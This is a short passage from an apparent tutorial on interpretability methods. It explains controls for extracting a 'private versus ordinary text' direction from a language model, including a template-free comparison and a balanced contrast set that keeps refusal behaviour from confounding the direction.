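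The last check is to apply the direction to plain text with no template and compare the gap between private and ordinary texts with the gap when the template is used. Suppose that in the earlier example, leaving out the opening sentence has the same effect as the label "no private". Private and ordinary texts are then 1.41 units apart along (3, 3), compared with 4.24 units when the labels match. Accuracy alone can be misleading here, because the direction might still sort every pair correctly although two thirds of the original gap came from the label.

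If the model refuses one group of texts more often than the other, the extracted direction still includes refusal, even with all of these controls. So the contrast set needs all four combinations of request and response, each in the same range of wordings.
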